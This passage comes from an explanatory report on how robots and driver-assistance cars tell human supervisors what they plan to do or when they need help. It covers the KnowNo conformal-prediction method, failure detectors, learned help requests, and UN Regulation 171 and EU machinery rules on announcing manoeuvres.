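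Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases. With a 15% allowance, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, so *q* is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the software keeps actions rated at least 0.2. Suppose the model rates four actions at 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and the unlisted option at almost zero. The first two actions remain, so the robot asks which one the person wants, perhaps the plastic bowl or the metal one.

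The guarantee is that the correct action will be among those kept at least 85% of the time:

P(correct action is kept) ≥ 1 − ε

This holds because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 341 places is 341/401, or just over 85%. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model's ratings. If the ratings are poor, the correct action often has a high score, which raises *q*, so the robot keeps more actions and asks for help more often.

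The allowance also determines how often a person has to answer. The table shows the same four ratings under three allowances, with invented cut-off values.

| Error allowance | Which of the 400 scores to take | Its value | Ratings kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 281st smallest | 0.60 | 0.55 | Acts |
| 15% | 341st smallest | 0.80 | 0.55, 0.30 | Asks about two actions |
| 5% | 381st smallest | 0.93 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 | Asks about three actions |

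The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 cases an engineer might have collected. The true figure for any one set could be lower, and by the standard formula about one set in a hundred would give 81% or less. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate with a stricter allowance than the one they promise. In this example, an allowance of about 11% would make it 99% likely that the set in use gives at least 85%.

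Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment. If the robot kept the correct action 85% of the time at each of three steps, and the errors were independent, it would keep the correct action at all three only 61% of the time. KnowNo therefore treats each whole task as one calibration case, and its score is 1 minus the lowest rating the model gave the correct action at any step. A three-step task in which the correct actions had ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.35 would score 0.65. The resulting cut-off applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

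### How often KnowNo asks

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots with deliberately ambiguous instructions. One worked in an office kitchen, where each instruction needed a single decision. The other sorted toy food on a table according to a person's tastes, about which the software had only partial information. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler method, which adds up the ratings, starting with the highest, until they reach a chosen total. They adjusted the total so that both methods should choose the right plan equally often.

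| | Kitchen | Sorting food |
|---|---|---|
| Target for success | 85% | 75% |
| Right plan, with KnowNo | 87% | 76% |
| Task completed, with KnowNo | 76% | 74% |
| Right plan, with no help at all | 62% | 41% |
| Decisions on which KnowNo asked | 67% | 58% |
| Decisions on which the simpler method asked | 81% | 72% |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan and asked fewer questions than the simpler method. But in the sorting task, the robot still asked at least once in 92% of trials, so a person would have had to stay nearby. Clearer instructions would presumably lead to fewer questions.

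A weaker language model made matters worse in the way the theory predicts. When the researchers replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two letters whatever they stood for, the right-plan rate in the kitchen task stayed at 87%, but the share of decisions that needed help rose from 67% to 86%. (They ran this comparison without the physical robot.)

### What the guarantee leaves out

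The 85% target includes tasks in which a person helped, so it is a poor measure of how well the robot does alone. In the kitchen, the robot acted without asking in 33% of tasks and had the wrong plan in 13%. Under the guarantee, the failure rate in the tasks where it didn't ask could be anywhere from zero, if it asked for help every time it had a wrong plan, to about 39%, if it never did.

A supervisor can catch an error more easily when the robot asks for help. If the correct action isn't on the robot's list, she can see that every choice is wrong and stop the robot, but nothing alerts her to an error when it acts without asking. A supervisor who reads "85% guaranteed" as a promise about the actions the robot takes without asking will check them less than she should.

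The guarantee also holds only for situations like the calibration cases. If a robot calibrated in one kitchen is used in another with different objects, or with a person who has different habits, its cut-off may be too lenient. Recalibrating takes time. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases and four hours for 400 multi-step tasks.

Even in a familiar kitchen, the model's list can omit the correct action. The fifth option exists for this reason, but it helps only if the model rates it highly enough to keep. A more serious problem arises when the robot's camera misses an object. If the text description mentions only the metal bowl, nothing in it makes "place the bowl in the microwave" ambiguous, and the robot will put metal in the microwave without asking for help. Ren and colleagues describe this as their main limitation, along with the assumption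 that the robot can carry out whatever it has chosen. That assumption often failed for the kitchen robot, which had the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks.

The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. Ren and colleagues did not test this assumption. They assumed faithful help and, in the sorting task, simulated a person with fixed tastes. Suppose a hurried supervisor in the kitchen picked a wrong action one time in ten. With questions on 67% of tasks, she would spoil up to 6.7% of all tasks, and the right-plan rate could fall from 87% to about 80%, below the target. A stricter allowance would lead to more questions and more of these mistakes, so it might lower the success rate instead of raising it.

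### Robots with no list of actions

KnowNo needs a short list of actions to rate. Many newer robots have no such list because they run on a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Researchers have therefore turned to detecting failure while the robot moves.

Their software looks for several signs that a robot may be in trouble. A model such as π0 plans 50 small movements, carries out the first five and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. If they give different movements for the same moment, the robot may be in trouble, as the Tempe car was when its labels kept changing. This check doesn't work for a model that plans one movement at a time, and it misses errors that a robot repeats in every plan. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes other detectors, some of which look for unfamiliar camera images. Others,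 like *SAFE* (2025), use a small network trained to recognise coming failure from the model's internal activity.

The software turns all this evidence into a failure score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Like *SAFE*, *FailureSpot* (2026) sets the threshold by conformal prediction, but it calibrates on runs in which the robot succeeded. The threshold changes during a task because some moments produce high scores even when nothing is wrong.

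KnowNo limits how often the correct action is left out, whereas a detector calibrated on successful runs limits how often a successful run sets off an alarm. This doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, of which 900 succeed, a limit of 5% on false alarms among successful runs means the supervisor can expect at most about 45 false alarms. The detector might catch 90 of the 100 failures or only 10 and still meet the guarantee.

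*VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold. This should catch more failures than either score alone, but it can also raise more false alarms. If each threshold allows false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the two together could raise them on up to 10%.

An alarm would be more useful if it also showed the supervisor what had gone wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested software that names the type of failure at the first alarm.

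| Share of failures named correctly | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 39% | 26% | 14% |
| Real robot | 57% | 16% | 20% |

These figures are for one of three ways of labelling the training data. With the other two, the software's accuracy on the real robot's new tasks was 13% and 22%, about the same as guessing. A plain alarm would help a supervisor more than one that often named the wrong problem and led her to look in the wrong place.

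An alarm also has to come early enough, so *FailureSpot* compares the time of each alarm with the time the failure began. Such measurements cover only the detector's performance, not how quickly a person understands the alarm or whether she can correct the robot.

### Learning when a question is worth asking

The four-legged robot in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* had software that learned to consider whether a person's help would be useful when deciding whether to ask for it. The software trained on records of 134 simulated missions. A request earned between 6 and 11 points if it led to useful human intervention and lost one point if it led to no progress. The software also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve.

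Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised the real robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one session, the robot never asked for help. In another, it sent an alert whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the other, the learned software decided when to ask. Participants also had to check the robot's object labels during every session.

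| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | None | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 52 | 44 | 39 |

With learned requests, the robot explored significantly more than in either of the other sessions, and people reported a significantly lower workload. With the fixed rule, the robot sent more alerts but explored less, so the timing of requests seems to matter more than their number. The difference in recovery time was not quite statistically significant. Trust did not differ clearly between the sessions, and people rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful, although the learned requests led to much better results.

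With the fixed rule, 17 alerts at 14 seconds each add up to about four of the ten minutes, compared with about two minutes for the learned requests. That time includes the robot's own recovery, so the supervisor may not have been busy for all of it. If she was, five robots with learned requests would take up all her time, leaving none to look for problems they hadn't reported.

### Do questions keep a supervisor watching?

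A question brings the supervisor's attention back to the robot, which might keep her engaged over a long shift. But she may also learn that the robot needs no attention unless it asks. Participants in the exploration study described some of both effects. They said the alerts reminded them to return to the robot while they were busy with labels, and one wrote that it was "great to have assistance while I was verifying objects". They also said the alerts reduced the need to monitor the robot continuously.

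The lower workload from less monitoring could be a benefit, if the robot reported every problem, or a sign of complacency, if it didn't. The study measured how far the robot explored and how people responded to alerts, but not whether they noticed problems that set off no alert. Its records were also not detailed enough to compare types of failure. The supervisors may have stopped looking for problems themselves, like the drivers in the Toronto simulator who waited for the beeps.

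Desai's operators got no instructions from their gauge, so they had to keep checking it and decide for themselves when to take over. They worked harder than operators without it, whereas the people who received requests from the four-legged robot reported less effort. A gauge may therefore keep people more involved than requests do, but it also adds work that they might not keep up over a full shift. This is only a plausible guess, because it compares two small studies with different robots and tasks.

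How often a robot asks questions probably matters too. The four-legged robot asked about once a minute in ten-minute sessions, which is often enough to keep most people at the screen. In the driving experiments on vigilance, attention declined over 40 minutes. If a warehouse robot asked only twice a day, its supervisor could stop watching for hours between questions, and better software would make the questions even rarer.

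A robot trained to ask for help only when help is useful learns not to ask when it meets a kind of obstacle that people have usually failed to free it from. This avoids wasted requests, but a supervisor who relies on alerts would get none when the robot was stuck there. The software could still show her that the robot had stopped making progress, without asking for help.

The work a question requires of the supervisor may matter as much as how often the robot asks. She can answer "the plastic bowl or the metal bowl?" without looking at the kitchen, so she could miss a towel on the hotplate. To answer the four-legged robot's request, people had to look at a map, work out why the robot was stuck and choose a point for it to walk to. That takes longer, but someone who has just studied the map has a better chance of seeing the next problem before the robot reports it.

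## Rules that require machines to announce their next move

International rules now allow some cars to announce a lane change and carry it out unless the driver stops it. A car in motorway traffic can't wait for an answer as easily as a robot that asks which bowl to use.

The rules are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which took effect on 22 September 2024. UNECE hosts the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree most of the EU's technical rules for vehicles. Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, notes that the rules matter in the EU, Russia and Japan but don't apply in the United States or Canada. The rules cover Level 2 systems, so the driver remains responsible.

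### What the car must tell the driver

Paragraph 5.5.4.1.1 of the regulation requires the car to tell the driver, among other things, whether the system is active and about any manoeuvre under way, any action the driver needs to take, any failure the system has detected, and any planned manoeuvre. Paragraph 5.5.4.1.6 adds that the car's messages must "encourage driver understanding of system's intended control outputs", which means the steering, braking and acceleration it is about to apply. Paragraph 5.5.4.1.9.1 requires the car to give at least three seconds' notice, "where possible", of a manoeuvre it starts by itself.

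The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of trajectory that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, so driving straight on towards a stopped lorry doesn't count. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the three-second rule with a display like the arrow in Toyota's simulator, which appeared only when the plan changed and did worse than markers that were always on.

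Two American crashes that Mütze cites show the limits of such a rule. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, Tesla's Autopilot steered a car into the wedge of paving where two roads divide, while the driver was probably playing a game on a phone. In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a truck driver failed to give way, and the driver of the car, who was relying on the automation, did not react. The car in Florida had no manoeuvre to announce. The software in California was probably trying to follow a lane, so it would have had none either.

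Paragraph 5.5.4.1.6 is broader, because carrying straight on at full speed is also an intended control output. A path drawn continuously on the windscreen would meet it well. But the paragraph doesn't specify a display or a time, and an approval authority would have trouble testing whether a message "encourages" understanding.

The regulation doesn't require a graded confidence signal. The nearest equivalent is a notice that the car has reached, or is approaching, a limit of the conditions it was designed for. The car can give that notice only for limits it can detect. Manufacturers must document the limits it can't detect and convince the authority that the system is safe anyway. The regulation therefore allows some failures to occur without warning and relies on the driver to catch them.

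### Consent and veto

UNECE distinguishes three kinds of manoeuvre by the driver's part in them.

| Manoeuvre | Who suggests it | What the driver has to do | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver | Command it | The car stays in its lane |
| Driver-confirmed | The car | Agree to it | The car stays in its lane |
| System-initiated | The car | Nothing, but she can stop it | The car carries it out |

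In every case, the car must not start the move if it has detected that the driver is disengaged or that there is a risk of collision in its path. The dangers left for the driver to catch are therefore mostly ones the software has missed, such as a motorcycle its sensors haven't picked up. An announcement can help because the driver can look in the mirror and see that the plan is wrong.

The difference between consent and veto matters most when the driver isn't paying attention. Suppose a car proposes 1,000 lane changes, ten of them unsafe. The driver is attentive for 90% of the proposals, and when attentive she recognises 80% of the unsafe ones. If the car needs her consent, and she gives it only when attentive, an average of 1.8 unsafe lane changes go ahead. If she can only veto, the average rises to 2.8, because the unsafe change proposed while she is inattentive also goes ahead.

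A driver must also veto a lane change in time. If she recognises 7.2 of the ten dangers but reacts too late to a quarter of those, another 1.8 unsafe lane changes go ahead, for a total of 4.6. If the car must wait for her consent instead, a slow decision only delays the lane change, and the regulation requires the car to give her enough time to confirm.

Requiring consent also has drawbacks. In this example, about 99 of the 990 safe lane changes come up while the driver is inattentive, so they happen late or not at all, and she may miss an exit. She may also start to confirm every proposal out of habit. If she does so even when she isn't paying attention, 2.8 unsafe lane changes go ahead, the same as with a veto and no deadline. To keep proposals worth reading, the regulation allows the car to suggest a manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason.

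### From reserved paragraphs to overtaking without asking

The original regulation set the three-second notice for system-initiated manoeuvres but marked the paragraphs for their detailed requirements as "Reserved". It also reserved space for hands-off driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the World Forum later adopted a supplement that removes references to system-initiated manoeuvres to keep readers from misinterpreting the regulation. This may have removed the three-second paragraph from the original version.

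Permission came through later versions, which UNECE calls series of amendments and maintains alongside the original.

| Version | What it adds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Manoeuvres that the driver commands or confirms | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| 01 series | System-initiated manoeuvres, and driving without requests to hold the wheel | In force since 26 September 2025 |
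| 02 series | System-initiated manoeuvres off the highway, and while the driver's hands are off the wheel | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the 01 series, and a United Nations notice (2025) gives the date it became binding. The additions in the 02 series, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), suggest that the 01 series allows system-initiated manoeuvres only on highways and only while the driver is holding the wheel. Under the 02 series, a car could overtake without asking the driver, on motorways with her hands off the wheel and on any road, including city streets, with her hands on it, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). ETSC is a road-safety organisation in Brussels, where Mütze is the automation specialist.

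The working party on automated vehicles endorsed the 02 series in January 2026, and governments adopted it that June (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). After a version is adopted, UNECE notifies the countries concerned, which have six months to block it before it takes effect (European Commission, 2025). UNECE sent the notification for the 01 series on 26 March 2025, and the series became binding on 26 September 2025.

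A version adopted in late June 2026 can't have completed the six months by early December. January 2027 is a reasonable guess for when it takes effect, because the first global rules for fully self-driving cars, adopted at the same round of meetings, take effect then (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

The notice period seems to have become stricter in the 01 series. A post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, describes a minimum of three seconds of continuous visual warning, with a sound or vibration, before the car starts to move sideways. The original required only visual information, and only "where possible". The GlobalAutoRegs summary of the 02 series lists changes to driver monitoring, warnings and testing, but no change to the notice period.

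Governments are also discussing where drivers may take their hands off the wheel. A draft supplement to the 01 series would allow this at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These roads would need at least two lanes, a barrier between directions, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, and no crossings or junctions at the same level as the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that China's expert found the idea incompatible with its road classes, while Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring. The working party sent the supplement to a vote in November 2026.

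### Are three seconds enough?

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 108 metres in three seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed experiments on takeover requests and found an average response time of 2.96 seconds, with wide variation. If a distracted driver had only three seconds' notice to take over, the average driver would respond just as the time ran out, and many would respond too late.

Level 3 cars that keep their own lane have a ten-second takeover rule, but IOTA's *dft concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems* describes a study for Britain's transport department in which some participants took longer than that, partly because they were careful when switching off the automation. A task as simple as putting the lid on a pen could also make it harder to resume control safely and in time.

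Stopping a lane change takes less work than taking over the driving. To take over after a distraction, a driver has to look up, work out where the other vehicles are, put her hands on the wheel and then do all the driving. A driver who has been watching the road already mostly knows where the other vehicles are. To stop the lane change, she only has to check the lane beside her and hold the wheel still. Under the regulation, the force she needs to override the car's steering must not exceed 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

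In an invented example, an attentive driver with her hands on the wheel takes 0.5 seconds to register the announcement, 1.2 to check the mirror and blind spot, 0.4 to decide and 0.3 to resist the steering. That totals 2.4 seconds and leaves her 0.6 to spare. If her hands are in her lap and need another 0.7 seconds to reach the wheel, the total is 3.1 and she is 0.1 seconds late. This shows why it matters that the 02 series combines hands-off driving with manoeuvres the car starts itself.

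Being slightly late needn't cause a collision, because it also matters when the manoeuvre is counted as starting. In the original text, a lane-change manoeuvre starts when a front tyre crosses the line, so the three seconds could include the time the car spends drifting towards it. If two cars 1.9 metres wide are centred in lanes of 3.5 metres, the gap between them is 1.6 metres, and 0.8 metres remain when the moving car's tyre reaches the line. At the sharpest extra sideways acceleration the regulation normally allows, 1.5 m/s², the car would cover that distance in less than half a second. A gentler lane change would give the driver more time.

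The indicator must also flash for at least three seconds before the tyre crosses the line, unless national rules allow less. If the car starts its indicator and shows its driver the message at the same time, the driver gets no more notice than the drivers behind.

A driver who is looking away when the announcement begins may have too little time to respond. The car is banned from starting a manoeuvre while she is disengaged, but a draft supplement to the 01 series, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would apply the ban only after she has been disengaged for more than two seconds. If she looks down as the announcement appears and looks up two seconds later, she has one second left, far less than the 2.4 she needs. The car may still go ahead because she is watching the road again. A sound could make her look up sooner.

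Under the original text, a car travelling faster than 10 km/h must warn the driver to look at the road once she has looked away for five seconds. Mütze calls that delay 2.5 times what is considered safe. The car must intensify the warning within another three seconds and, if she still doesn't respond, begin a safe stop within ten seconds after that. It can therefore continue for up to 18 seconds after she looks away, or 650 metres at 130 km/h, before it must begin to stop. The car can't start a new manoeuvre while it is warning her, but it can keep driving towards something it hasn't detected.

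### The objection and the regulators' case

ETSC's main objection is that the 02 series lets the car do more of the driving while the driver keeps all the legal responsibility. People are bad at monitoring for long periods, and a camera that checks whether a driver is facing the road can't detect whether she is thinking about it. Announcing a lane change would do little good if the driver trusts the system too much. Mütze argues that such a driver may watch a hazard develop and still not intervene, because she believes the car will deal with it.

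He also describes a study suggesting that users of Tesla's Autopilot stayed attentive because the system regularly met situations it couldn't handle. If so, each improvement in the software removes some of what keeps drivers alert. Mütze would prefer regulators to prohibit system-initiated lane changes at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe, and to focus on cars that take full responsibility. Level 3 cars don't remove the problem entirely, though, because they can hand control back to someone who has been doing something else.

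The regulators concede much of this in the introduction to the regulation. They warn that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less, and they acknowledge that driver monitoring can't directly detect a wandering mind. They respond by requiring monitoring of the driver's hands and eyes, escalating warnings, a car that the driver can override at any time, and manufacturers' reports on how their systems perform in use.

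Evidence from the road has had less influence on the amendments. At the January 2026 meeting, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each series was meant to add new uses, not to correct safety problems in the last one. The working party's chair said that the regulation was expected to improve safety and that safety data would be welcome. Norway welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but was concerned that the draft might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

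The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's most capable driver-assistance system for use in the Netherlands after more than 18 months of assessment and testing. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW argues that continuous, strict monitoring of the driver makes the system at least as safe as other assistance systems, and that such systems improve road safety when drivers use them properly.

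In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, ETSC replies that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. Both claims can be true, because a system can be as safe as its competitors and still be no safer than an ordinary car with automatic emergency braking. RDW's claim also depends on proper use, and ETSC argues that drivers will not keep supervising properly.

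The Dutch approval could lead to changes in Regulation 171. RDW used an exemption for technology that doesn't fit the EU's common rules, and ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that the system appears to go beyond even the 02 series. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU governments may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to extend the approval to the whole Union. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* notes that if they agree, the Commission would have to seek to align the regulation with the approval.

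### What drivers see in cars on sale

Some production cars already show more than the three-second rule requires. Tesla's cars, for example, can draw their intended path as a blue line on the center touchscreen. A setting has also let American owners of some Tesla systems turn off lane-change confirmation, so that the car changes lanes unless the driver stops it.

Under Regulation 171, it matters where a car displays its planned path, because the car's driver monitoring counts glances at the dashboard and instrument panel as looking away from the road. A driver who studies the path on a dashboard screen therefore has five seconds before the car warns her, even though she is using the display as intended. A head-up display would let her see the path while facing the road, as in the simulators where drawn paths worked best.

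The published arguments over Tesla's system don't establish whether such a line helps on real roads. ETSC cites research on assisted driving as a whole, footage from Dutch roads, and two US investigations of Tesla's system, one into cars running red lights and the other into a failure to warn the driver. This evidence concerns the system's behavior and doesn't show whether drivers who see the line catch errors sooner. RDW credits the driver monitoring. Comparing the crash rates of cars with and without a drawn path would not isolate its effect, because the cars also differ in their sensors, software and drivers. A better test would be to add the display to some cars of one model through a software update, leave the others unchanged, and record how often and how early drivers in each group intervene.

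Crash reports alone would miss most of the benefit of announcing maneuvers. UNECE defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that sends someone for medical help or sets off airbags or similar protection. If a driver sees an announced lane change, notices a motorcycle and holds the wheel still, there is no collision to report. The 02 series adds periodic reports with specified measurements. These would be more useful for judging announcements if they included the lane changes that drivers stopped.

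### Robots that must explain themselves

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is due to apply from 20 January 2027. The mandatory health and safety requirements in its Annex III include one for machines whose behaviour or logic is designed to evolve by itself and which work with varying degrees of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a form they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why".

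The regulation excludes seagoing vessels and motor vehicles covered by the EU's approval rules, so it does not apply to the ships and cars discussed above. It also excludes aircraft, machines designed specially for military or police use, and machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories. This clause would cover a factory arm or warehouse robot that learns from experience, but it would not require an arm that repeats a fixed program to announce its plans.

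Under Regulation 171, a car needs a justifiable reason to propose a lane change, but it doesn't have to tell the driver that reason. This may be sensible, because the driver has little time to read. If a robot can stand still while its operator reads, giving a reason could help the operator find a mistake, as it did in some of the experiments with uncrewed vehicles.

Giving a reason can also make a bad plan more convincing, and the clause doesn't require manufacturers to show that their explanations help people reject wrong plans. It also sets no minimum notice, so a robot could explain clearly why it is about to swing its arm, but do so only half a second before it moves. That might be too late for a person standing next to it.
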